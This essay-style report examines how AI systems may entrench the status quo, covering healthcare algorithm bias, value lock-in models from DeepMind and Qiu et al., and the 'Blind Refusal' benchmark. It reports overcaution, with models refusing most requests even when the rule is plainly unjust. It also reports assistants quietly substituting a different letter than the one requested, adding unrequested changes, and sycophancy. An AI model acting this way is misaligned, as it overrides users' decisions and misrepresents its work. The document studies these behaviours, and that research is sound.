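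*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests a simpler explanation, which is that data scientists, ethics staff and clinicians did not know enough to spot the problem. That could well explain why nobody questioned the cost target. Training would do less about a target that people understood and kept because it was profitable. One insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reported using algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including marketing and keeping members.

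### A fairer list in the same system

This case counts against the view that AI is conservative by construction. Researchers measured the algorithm's bias and removed most of it in a test, using existing statistical methods. The doctors who reviewed the algorithm's suggestions corrected much less of it. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

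Critics can answer that the correction improves a list but leaves the health system unchanged. Green and Viljoen use the term "formalist incorporation" for answering an objection by adding another variable or measure. They cite a project that stalled because of community resistance. Its designers replied that they could model the families' concerns as further objectives. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) recommend fixing many biased algorithms but warn that a technical solution can "paper over a system that needs fundamental change". They see this danger when ethnicity influences nearly every piece of information the algorithm uses.

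The critics are right that the correction is narrow. It gives places to sicker patients by taking them from healthier ones, and it does nothing about the $1,801 gap or the reasons Black patients are sicker. But a list that doctors drew up by hand would have the same limits, so the critics are mainly objecting to rationing care within an unequal system, whether or not a computer does it. Green and Viljoen accept that such reforms have significant value. Green's book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026), which has the same title as their paper, sets out practical steps for data scientists who want to do more.

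It is harder to tell whether a fairer list delays larger reforms, as Weizenbaum's argument implies. A hospital that can show its selection is fair may face less pressure to add places. But leaving a biased list in place does not guarantee reform. Obermeyer and colleagues note that scholars had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, and the gap was still there.

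The correction also depended on luck and goodwill. A patient who just missed the cut-off had little chance of noticing a pattern, like the loan applicants whom lenders scored one at a time. The bias came to light because a hospital shared its data, and the manufacturer chose to cooperate. If either had refused, patients would have had no obvious way to challenge the target.

### Can a language model narrow what people imagine?

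A hospital algorithm affects who gets care, but a language model could also affect what people think is possible. In *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) use the term "aspirational harm" for cases where AI distorts or reduces the ideas and images people use to imagine other ways of living. This can happen even if every picture is accurate and respectful. They imagine an AI careers adviser that encourages girls to go into science by showing them successful women, all of whom are tough and thrive in male-dominated workplaces. The adviser has corrected one stereotype, but a girl who isn't like them may decide science is not for her.

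Their argument draws on system justification, a theory in social psychology that people tend to defend existing arrangements, even ones that put them at a disadvantage. Fazelpour and Magnani suggest that models trained on what such people write could reproduce this tendency and make alternatives seem less plausible or more threatening. Users may then repeat these ideas in their own writing, which can become training data for later models.

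For example, they asked DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to show Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040. Schoolgirls had been central to the 2022 protests against Iran's compulsory hijab and wider restrictions on women. The pictures showed holographic tablets, drones and green buildings, but the girls still wore hijabs. Before drawing anything, the system expanded the short request into a detailed description, a step users do not normally see. One such description included hijabs with interactive displays, which may partly explain the result.

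A picture of bareheaded girls would also have been a guess about 2040. But the system treated technology as likely to change and the dress code as fixed, so a user who wanted a different future had to think of it first. Fazelpour and Magnani list several possible causes, including safeguards that treat technological change as more neutral than political change. If that is the cause, the result came from a cautious default. They stress that their test was informal, not an audit, and they do not claim to know the cause.

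The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. Experiments have shown that AI can shift opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that favoured one side. The participants' own views moved towards the assistant's. But the researchers chose which side the assistant took, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models push people towards the status quo. Psychologists have studied system justification in people for years, but it remains conjecture that models inherit it from their training text, or that seeing their output makes people give up hope of change. Fazelpour and Magnani themselves cite research showing that skewed portrayals do not reliably predict what viewers come to believe.

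A model could also preserve existing arrangements through ordinary advice. Suppose a woman asks what salary to request, and the model suggests less than it would to a man because women have earned less in the past. If she takes the advice, her lower salary may later serve as evidence of what women earn.

Fazelpour and Magnani also cite a May 2025 incident in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told users that its creators had instructed it to accept claims of a "white genocide". xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The incident supports their concern that a few companies control what a great many people read, but it has little to do with system justification, because the claim was a fringe conspiracy theory and not a defence of existing arrangements.

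Researchers could test the central conjecture more directly by asking several models to describe ordinary life in many countries in 2040 and counting how often the descriptions include changes to laws and customs as well as to gadgets. They could then show the results to one group of people but not to another, and ask both groups which reforms they think could happen.

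## Personal assistants that hold people to their past values

A personal assistant with a memory uses what a user has said and done to guess what she wants, so the status quo it protects may be her own past preferences. Suppose the tenant told her assistant three years ago, before she met her partner, that she liked a quiet building and was glad of the ten-night guest limit. Now she wants to repeal the limit. The assistant has to weigh this one recent request against three years of contrary evidence.

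*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for tailoring models to individuals, but concedes that users might get stuck with their current values because the system makes those values so comfortable. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (July 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind present a mathematical model of how this could happen to a whole population. They imagine a society that keeps changing, where everyone has a personal assistant.

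### How an assistant slows its user

The model describes each user's situation with three sets of numbers. V is what she values now, M is the assistant's picture of what she values, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in current social conditions. E moves over time, for example when a population ages or an economy shifts from farming to industry. At each step the assistant revises its picture:

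M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

Here λ is the AI learning rate. At 0.1, the assistant keeps 90 per cent of its old picture and takes 10 per cent from the user's present values. The user changes as well:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration

The user's learning weight, w, measures how strongly experience moves her towards E. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", which they admit is an unusual use of the term. It measures how strongly conversation with the assistant moves her towards its picture of her. That picture is an average of her past, so if she has changed, the conversation moves her back towards how she used to be.

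If E moves steadily at speed v, the user and the assistant end up following it at the same speed, some distance behind. The user's distance from E is:

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

With λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the assistant closes a tenth of the gap between its picture of the user's values and her current values at each step. For that picture to keep moving at speed v, it must trail her by 10v. The assistant pulls her back by half that gap, or 5v, so she needs a push of 6v from experience to advance at speed v. Experience closes only a twentieth of her distance from E at each step, so she must be 120v away from E.

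The user's learning weight is 0.05 throughout the table. The last column comes from solving the same equations for a single sudden change in E, without random exploration.

| AI learning rate | Alignment strength | Lag behind steady change | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 20 × drift speed | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 × drift speed | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 120 × drift speed | 80 |
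| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 × drift speed | 27 |

An assistant that learns quickly does much less harm than one that learns slowly, because its picture of the user is more recent. But Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift, a pull of any fixed strength adds to the lag. The result depends on the basic model's assumption that the assistant can only remind the user of her past. A real assistant might tell the tenant that the building next door dropped its guest limit without trouble, which would speed up her learning.

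### Shocks and the trust trap

In one set of simulations, Tomašev and colleagues modelled a sudden social change by moving E by 0.8, in a space where each value runs from −1 to 1. They counted the steps until average utility, their measure of how well people's values fit their circumstances, returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when assistants pulled harder, and much longer when alignment strength was above 0.25 and the AI learning rate was below 0.1.

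In a harsher test, they moved E by 1.5 at step 30 and ran the simulation to step 150. People whose assistants had a strength of 0.1 fell far behind but recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strength of 0.5 stayed far behind. Tomašev and colleagues call the second group trapped, but they prove in an appendix that the system always recovers from a single shock. With the default learning rates, the equations imply that the second group would still have about 37 per cent of the gap to close at step 150, compared with 6 per cent for the first.

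Lock-in in this model is therefore a delay, but the length of a step is not specified. Eighty steps could mean eighty days, which would hardly matter, or eighty months.

People kept using their assistants throughout the second test. In the model, a user turns away from an assistant when its picture of her no longer matches what she values, and she does not check either against E. If E moved steadily at the default drift speed of 0.002 per step, a user with a strength-0.5 assistant would end up 0.24 away from E but only 0.02 away from the assistant's picture of her. At that distance, she would use it 99.8 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "trust trap", in which the assistant fits the user well because both are out of date. A sycophantic assistant, one that flatters users by agreeing with them, makes the trap harder to escape by hiding even this small gap.

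In an extended version of the model, E moves partly towards the average of what people value, much as laws change when legislators respond to voters. Users who change slowly then slow institutions down too, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. Suppose institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, an invented figure equal to the users' learning weight, and the AI learning rate is 0.1. With no pull from assistants, society moves at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With a pull of strength 0.1, it moves at a third of that speed, and with a pull of 0.5, at a seventh.

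### Reform or conformity

All these results count distance from E as a loss, because the model assumes that a best set of values exists for current conditions and that people do well to adopt it. But powerful people create some of those conditions. Suppose the building's board begins evicting tenants who complain about the guest limit. Tenants who accept the limit now fare better than those who fight it, so E moves towards acceptance. The model would count the tenant's continued opposition as a failure to adapt, and an assistant that kept reminding her why she objected would count as holding her back. If the board instead raised the limit because the neighbours had come to agree with her, the model would count continued support for the ten-night limit as the same kind of failure, so its scores don't distinguish reform from conformity.

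Among the model's limitations, Tomašev and colleagues note that some social change is harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that assistants tied to people's earlier preferences might protect against such change. In a country sliding into dictatorship, an assistant that held people to what they valued five years ago could be better than one that followed their current values.

Their proposed remedy, "adaptive alignment", has the same weakness. The assistant pulls less and learns faster when its user is far from E, which helped users recover from a shock in simulations. But the assistant needs some way to locate E, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that developers would have to use proxy signals. Whoever chooses the proxy decides which users count as out of date. If the proxy is majority opinion, the assistant will stop supporting a dissenter's values because hardly anyone shares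 them.

### What assistants do when people change

Simply raising the AI learning rate requires no view about E, but the assistant must notice when its user has changed. Current models are poor at this. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. One user, who liked Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but she mentions only the new job. When the models got a changed preference wrong, all 25 picked the outdated one more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. The questions were deliberately hard, since the researchers kept only those that five models had failed without seeing the history. Adding one sentence that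 stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points, so a user can partly fix the problem by saying that she has changed her mind.

An assistant can also update too quickly. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after events the participants had planned. Only 17.5 per cent of those events were followed by a large change, in which two to five of six related preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that assumed every new experience had changed its user's mind would usually be wrong. The study covered everyday matters such as food, daily rhythms and attitudes to risk, so it provides little evidence about how fast people change their political views.

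Developers have some control over how quickly an assistant updates its picture of a user's preferences. In one case from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a memory system that crossed out stale preferences, including a taste for pork, served the user better than one that retrieved old remarks. Standard tests give developers little reason to build such systems because, as *BeliefShift* (2026) points out, the tests assume that whatever a user has said stays true.

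An assistant can also understand what its user wants now and still act on what she wanted before. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models spend ten rounds advising a simulated executive about removing an employee. The executive then made the opposite decision and asked for a document to carry it out. The models supplied it in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they complied every time. More than a third of the documents the models did supply contained changes nobody had requested, often an apology.

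Yang then tested how people respond in an experiment with 360 participants. Each first helped write a letter promoting an investment and later asked the assistant for a letter cancelling it. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. For one group of 60, it produced a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference. Forty-five people sent that letter, and 11 of them still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. They rated this assistant as no pushier than one that did as they asked.

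The experiment also comes close to measuring how much the assistant influenced participants. By the end, 70 per cent of the group that received the altered letter favoured suspension, compared with 43 per cent of those whose assistant had complied. Many people in the second group had therefore moved back towards their earlier position without any push from the assistant. But the experiment covered one session with fictional money, and participants could not edit the letter themselves.

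People sometimes want an assistant to hold them to their past values. One programmer in Yang's collection of user reports told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Unlike the participants who received the suspension letter, this programmer had chosen the default.

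To test the DeepMind model properly, researchers would randomly assign people to assistants with or without long memories and follow them for a year or more. If people with long-memory assistants changed their minds more slowly after a move or a new job, researchers could estimate how strongly the assistants pull people toward their past values and how many weeks of delay this causes. The trial could not show that the slower group was worse off, because locating E requires first judging which values suit the times.

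### One model learning from everybody

The DeepMind model gives each person a separate assistant. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, instead consider a single AI that learns from all its users while they learn from it. In their formal model, N participants, one AI and N − 1 people, try to estimate an unknown number:

1. Each person takes a noisy measurement and combines it with earlier ones.
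2. The AI combines everyone's estimates and announces the result.
3. Each person adjusts their estimate towards the announcement, treating the AI as an independent source. Its answer already contains their own view, so they count their own evidence twice.
4. The AI learns from these overconfident estimates and announces a new result, and the cycle repeats.

The outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ1) and how much each person trusts the AI (λ2), where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. Neither is the λ of the DeepMind model. The group never settles on the truth if:

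(N − 1)λ1λ2 > 1

The left side is the factor by which recycled confidence grows each time it passes from the AI to the people and back. When the factor is above 1, that confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs the fresh measurements, which accumulate at a steady rate. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the factor at 0.9, where estimates approached the truth, and 15 at 1.1, where every run converged on a false value.

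With a hundred people and one AI, the condition holds whenever both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but they add that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. If the AI treated all hundred people together as no better informed than one person, λ1 would be 0.01, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also does not specify how large the error will be, so a group could lock in an answer that is very nearly right.

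The two models seem to imply opposite advice for developers. In the DeepMind model, an assistant that learns faster from its user does less harm, while in Qiu and colleagues' model, an AI that gives its users more weight brings the group closer to lock-in. Both could be right, because a user is the best authority on what she wants but a poor source of facts if she is repeating what the AI told her.

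Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the U.S. Supreme Court earlier. The same model played an authority that read the group's opinions and reported back. On every topic, the range of opinion shrank and the group ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

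The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as having expertise and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance. The authority also had to choose one of the existing beliefs, which left little room for a new idea or a compromise. The simulation shows that the loop can produce convergence, but it is weak evidence about how much real people would converge.

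### Falling diversity in ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They counted a set of conversations as diverse if two concepts picked at random were usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

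Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among people talking to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues then examined three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of one of the models. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three, although the result for the last GPT-3.5 update depended on the measure. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, after controlling for other differences, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

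A sudden turn is more informative than a gradual decline, because most other influences change smoothly. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. It may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it more of them. The measure also records what people discuss, not what they believe, and two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate will mention many of the same concepts. Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

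They propose randomised trials, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. A trial of the loop itself would need one group whose model kept learning from that group's conversations and another whose model learned only from outsiders' conversations. If the hypothesis is right, opinions in the first group should converge more, and its members should respond less to contrary evidence. Companies that run chatbots could run such a trial most easily, since they control what their models learn from.

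### Whose values become locked in

Even a successful trial would leave out part of what people fear about lock-in. Qiu and colleagues' formal model defines lock-in as the permanent entrenchment of a false belief, which suits questions with a measurable answer. Their paper also mentions slavery and racism as harmful beliefs that a population might converge on, but the equations assume there is a true value, and a guest limit has none. A bad rule can also survive without false beliefs if only owners can vote on it.

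In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define global value lock-in as occurring when powerful actors who might have adopted many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. Toby Ord, co-author of the reversal test, had defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it would require them to specify who is able to make a change. The philosopher William MacAskill sees a similar difficulty in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), because in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in charge could change course but never will.

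In the past, regimes changed because rulers died, foreigners invaded, new technology favoured new values or subjects rebelled. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all of these causes. A dominant government could store its founding values without error, have AI systems enforce them, and watch for rebels. MacAskill adds that values could also persist without a dictator. New generations have often brought new moral views, but if people can design the minds that come after them, they may design minds that agree with them. The DeepMind simulations have no generational change, because the same people live through the whole run.

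In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that permanent lock-in requires one power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. He thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario that could achieve this, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen. His objection applies to permanent lock-in, but a personal assistant could delay its user's change of mind by a few years without imposing values everywhere.

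Finnveden and colleagues think some stability can be good. They suggest that people might want to make basic human rights permanent, and that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is procedural conservatism on a very long timescale, and its results depend on who gets to vote.

Both formal models include some kinds of unequal influence. Qiu and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where the AI trusts some people more than others. Tomašev and colleagues add well-connected individuals whose outdated values spread further through a social network, and developers who train assistants towards fixed company values. The developers' influence can be large. Suppose two groups start with opposite values, +1 and −1, and the company's values are at 0. If the assistants have a strength of 0.1 and learn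 from the company as fast as from their users, each group ends up halfway to the company's position, even if the two groups never meet.

But neither model includes power over the rules people live under, which is different from influence over what they think. When Tomašev and colleagues let institutions respond to people, the institutions follow the average of everyone's values, as if every resident of the building had a vote. If they followed only the owners' average, the guest limit would change only as fast as the owners did, even if assistants that updated instantly helped all the tenants change their minds within a week.

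## A test of whether AI models help people break unjust rules

Tenants who have no vote on the guest limit can still break it. The tenant could let her partner stay an eleventh night openly, with a letter to the board explaining why, or secretly. If she asks her AI assistant for help with either plan, it has to decide whether she should obey the rule. In a large test published in April 2026, models refused most such requests, even when the rule was plainly unjust.

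### When lawbreaking is justified

The best-known account of principled lawbreaking is *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from the American philosopher's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*. It defines civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice, so they act openly, give fair notice and accept the penalty to show that they are sincere and still respect the legal system. They need not break the law they object to. People who oppose a harsh treason law, for example, can trespass or disobey traffic rules instead of committing treason.

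Rawls was writing about a nearly just democracy, and he proposed three conditions for justified disobedience there:

1. The injustice is substantial and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. Rawls thought that people should normally leave tax laws to the political process, because it is hard to tell whether a tax is fair.
2. Protesters have already made ordinary appeals in good faith and failed. They need not have tried everything, since it is always possible to make another speech.
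3. If many groups have equally strong cases, they coordinate, because too much disobedience at once could weaken respect for a just constitution.

Within these limits, Rawls considered civil disobedience one of the "stabilizing devices" of a constitutional system, alongside elections and independent courts, because it helps correct injustices. He did not apply these limits to badly unjust regimes, where he thought more forceful resistance could be justified.

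The tenant's case would be weak under these conditions if she had never asked the board to change the limit. It would be stronger if the board had ignored petitions for years and tenants had no vote. However, Rawls had governments in mind, not the owners of a block of flats.

Other philosophers have found his account too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes Kimberley Brownlee's view that disobedience is civil if it aims to communicate with the public. On this view, people may act in secret if they take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American mass surveillance. Candice Delmas goes further and defends some "uncivil" disobedience, which may be covert, evasive, offensive or violent. One example is sheltering migrants whom the state wants to deport. She argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law,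 such as fairness and the duty to support just institutions, can also oblige people to resist injustice.

Delmas and several other critics think the standard account itself protects the status quo. They argue that it discourages resistance, partly because people compare today's protesters with an idealised picture of the American civil rights movement. An assistant that followed Rawls might help the tenant write her open letter to the board but would not help her hide her partner, while one that followed Delmas might help with both if the board's conduct were bad enough.

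### What people learn when somebody breaks a rule

Another argument for tolerating some lawbreaking is that it informs everyone else. The security engineer Moxie Marlinspike made this argument in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), just after the first reports of the surveillance programmes Snowden exposed. Colorado and Washington had recently legalised marijuana, and Minnesota had legalised same-sex marriage, although its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Marlinspike asked readers to imagine that the police in these states had caught every offender since the 1850s. Voters could hardly have decided that marijuana should be legal if nobody had ever used it, or that same-sex couples should be able to marry if nobody had ever seen such a couple.

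The argument exposes a gap in Chesterton's rule about fences. A reformer can learn from old records why somebody put up a fence, but may not learn from them what would happen without it. If everyone in the building obeys a limit of ten guest nights, nobody finds out whether twenty would cause trouble.

Marlinspike probably overstates how much reform depends on crime. People can also learn from places where a practice is legal, or from trials that the authorities permit. American voters could have looked at the Netherlands, where officials had tolerated cannabis sales since the 1970s. But Marlinspike also argued that people's sense of what they want comes from how they live, and that talking about other ways of living is a poor substitute for experience. A foreign example may have little effect on someone who has never met anyone living that way.

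Lawbreaking can also show that a rule is right. Drunk drivers supplied much of the evidence for limits on drinking and driving by killing and injuring other people. The argument from information is therefore strongest when the people who take the risk are the ones who would be harmed.

The main reply is that letting people break bad rules weakens good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a version of this argument from the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt about whether officials should punish civil disobedience. He argues that any principle that lets officials excuse justified lawbreaking will lead them to excuse some unjustified lawbreaking too. Other people may then take good laws less seriously. Critics add that a minority that breaks a law after losing the vote puts its own judgement above everyone else's, though this objection has little force against people who had no vote.

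Greenawalt's argument applies even more strongly to an AI assistant, because it usually gets only one side's account. A landlord who wants to ignore the fire code will probably call it absurd, and may believe it is.

### Building 1,290 requests

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models can tell rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. A refusal is "blind" if the model declines without considering whether the rule is defensible. The test consists of 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote in the style of ordinary users. In 209 of them the rule is sound, so a good model should refuse. The rest fall into four groups, based on the type of reason for breaking the rule.

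| Family | What is wrong | An example of the kind of rule or situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound rule | Nothing | A speed limit near a school |
| Illegitimate authority | Whoever made the rule had no right to | A city council tries to regulate trade between states |
| Defective content | Nobody could reasonably defend the rule | All residents pay the same for a pool that only the richer section can use |
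| Unfair application | The rule may be fine, but its enforcement is not | An employer warns one worker about a side job and ignores a colleague's |
| Justified exception | The rule is good, but the circumstances are extraordinary | A parent speeds to hospital with a child who is having an allergic reaction |

Pattison and colleagues combined these families with 19 kinds of authority, leaving out a few implausible pairings. The authorities include governments, armies, employers, landlords, housing associations, churches, families and online platforms. Many of the rules are therefore not laws. Some scholars propose building agents that obey the law, but even such an agent would need another reason to enforce a club's dress code.

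Each request had to pass two automated checks. The first rejected cases that gave a model another good reason to refuse, such as a request for forged documents, and cases that left out facts a reader would need to judge the rule. To pass the second, a case had to involve a rule that a politically moderate, impartial person would immediately agree was unjust, wrongly applied or illegitimate. A ban on vegetable gardens in front yards failed because someone could defend it on grounds of appearance or pests. A third check flagged, but did not remove, requests that a model could answer fully only by giving knowledge that is dangerous in itself, for example about weapons or hacking.

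Two human reviewers also read 100 requests from a pilot version; one accepted 83 per cent of them and the other 84 per cent. The researchers used the reviewers' comments to write the first automated check. The reviewers then examined 200 of the final requests, and each accepted 98 per cent.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, testing some models both with and without extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 graded the answers without being told which model had written them. An answer counted as help only if the user could do what they had asked about after reading it. Otherwise it was either a hard refusal, which barely engaged with the request, or a deflection, which offered sympathy, general information or alternatives. GPT-5.4 also recorded whether the answer addressed the reason for doubting the rule.

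Two reviewers also graded 200 of the answers. They agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether the model had helped, with scores of 0.89 and 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were only 0.59 and 0.51 on whether the answer had considered the rule's defect, because GPT-5.4 tended to mark answers as considering the defect when the reviewers did not.

### Three refusals in every four requests

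The models helped with 24.6 per cent of requests to break defective rules and 4.2 per cent of requests to break sound ones. They were therefore somewhat sensitive to whether a rule deserved to be followed, but they still refused about three quarters of the people who had a good reason to break one. The need for dangerous knowledge explains only part of these refusals. The models still refused 59.6 per cent of requests to break defective rules when answering required no such knowledge.

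The models helped most often when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate (32.9 per cent of cases) and least often when the user had a justified exception to a good rule (22.7 per cent). Pattison and colleagues suggest that models may assess claims about who has authority more easily than claims about a rule's content or application. The pattern also resembles procedural conservatism, which stresses how a rule came about.

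Models considered the rule's defect in 57.5 per cent of the defective-rule cases, compared with 4.5 per cent of the sound-rule cases. Since GPT-5.4 over-counted, the true figures are probably lower. Even so, in many answers models acknowledged that a rule was questionable and then declined to help. By GPT-5.4's count, they did this in more than half of their refusals in defective-rule cases.

The models differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The table covers five of the 18 configurations, and the GPT-5.4 row is for the version with reasoning switched off.

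| Model | Helped break sound rules | Helped break defective rules | Helped break defective rules when no dangerous knowledge was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 33.5% | 58.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 38.8% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 33.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.5% | 13.1% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models were the most restrictive family. Their five configurations helped with 7.7 to 10.8 per cent of requests to break defective rules, and extended reasoning made almost no difference to the main model. xAI's Grok 4 helped far more often, but it also helped with a third of requests to break sound rules, and with 61.4 per cent of those that needed no dangerous knowledge. It was more permissive than the other models but no better at telling sound rules from defective ones.

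Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to what the researchers wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 considered whether the rule was defective in 70.2 per cent of all its answers, including those about sound rules, compared with 32.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro helped users break defective rules slightly more often. How often a model discusses a rule's legitimacy seems fairly separate from how often it helps people break defective rules.

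The results also allow a rough estimate of the problem that worried Greenawalt. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for help in breaking a rule, and that the rule is sound in 900 cases and defective in 100. At the rates in the table, Grok 4 would help break about 302 sound rules and 58 defective ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would help break about 26 sound rules and 33 defective ones, and GPT-5.4 about 9 sound rules and 10 defective ones.

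GPT-5.4 helps break the fewest sound rules in this example, but it doesn't help 90 of the 100 people with a good case. Claude Opus 4.6 would help 23 more of them, but it would also help break 17 more sound rules. Whether that is a good trade depends on what those 17 rules protect. It would be a bad trade if they were fire codes and a reasonable one if they were parking rules. The 900-to-100 split is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

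### What counted as a refusal

The 75.4 per cent refusal rate combines answers that vary widely in usefulness. In one case, a volunteer who leaves drinking water in the desert for refugees wanted to continue undetected after a new law made this a crime. A small version of GPT-5.4 declined, but offered to draft a message to civil liberties organisations, look into legal protections for humanitarian work and suggest established groups with legal support. Such an answer counts as a refusal because the volunteer still could not do what they had asked, though it might do more to change the law than a successful secret trip would.

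Some refusals were also based on a real danger. A new rule required an emergency doctor to report patients' immigration status, and the doctor wanted to treat patients without doing so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to help with the doctor's proposed workaround, explaining that it could lead to missed allergies and medication errors. Someone who thought the reporting rule was monstrous might have given the same warning.

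Pattison and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, which counts only refusals that neither considered the rule's defect nor named a separate harm. Across the 18 configurations, these averaged about 14 per cent of responses to requests involving defective rules. The share was 2.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 17.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 24.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The real shares may be higher, because GPT-5.4 graded the answers and overcounted those that considered the defect or named a separate harm. Still, refusals that met the stricter measure were much less common than refusals overall.

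The study also does not show that models block lawful reform. The researchers told Gemini to write requests for help breaking a rule, and to avoid requests for help filing a complaint or consulting a lawyer. Earlier versions of the dataset had contained many of these lawful requests, which the researchers considered the main fault. A model that refused nearly everything in this test might still have written the tenant's letter to the board, explained the repeal procedure and found her a lawyer. A follow-up could test this by pairing each request to break a rule with a request to challenge the same rule lawfully.

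Most of the requests are not civil disobedience in Rawls's sense either, because he required openness and many of these users want to avoid detection. Civil disobedience is only one of the test's 34 detailed reasons for breaking a rule. If the tenant hides her partner for a few extra nights, she gets what she wants, but the board hears no argument and the limit stays in force for everyone else. Marlinspike would answer that quiet rule-breaking still matters, because the neighbours may notice that her partner has been staying for months and nothing bad has happened.

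The selection of obvious injustices also limits the findings. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how models handle contested rules, and reformers usually fight over rules that many people still defend. In 1955 Rosa Parks broke a city ordinance in Montgomery, Alabama, that required Black passengers to give up their bus seats to white ones. Parks's case might well have failed the researchers' second check if a moderate white resident of Montgomery had applied it that year. What an impartial person finds obviously unjust depends on the date, so the check takes the moral views of its time as a baseline.

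The researchers also treated each user's story as true. A controlled test required this, but a real assistant cannot confirm that the father is violent or that the board enforces its rule against only one family. Some caution about such stories is reasonable, and the study cannot distinguish it from indifference to injustice. Developers' own rules on illegal activity may also account for some refusals. The researchers used the models without the standing instructions that companies add to their products, so a model inside an app may behave differently.

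Pattison and colleagues raise a longer-term concern that their test does not measure. People have long exchanged advice about bad rules on public forums, where others can find it later. If they ask AI models privately instead, and the models refuse, that shared archive will stop growing. This resembles a weak form of Marlinspike's perfect enforcement because fewer people would discover what others have tried, even though the models catch nobody.

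### A preference for doing nothing

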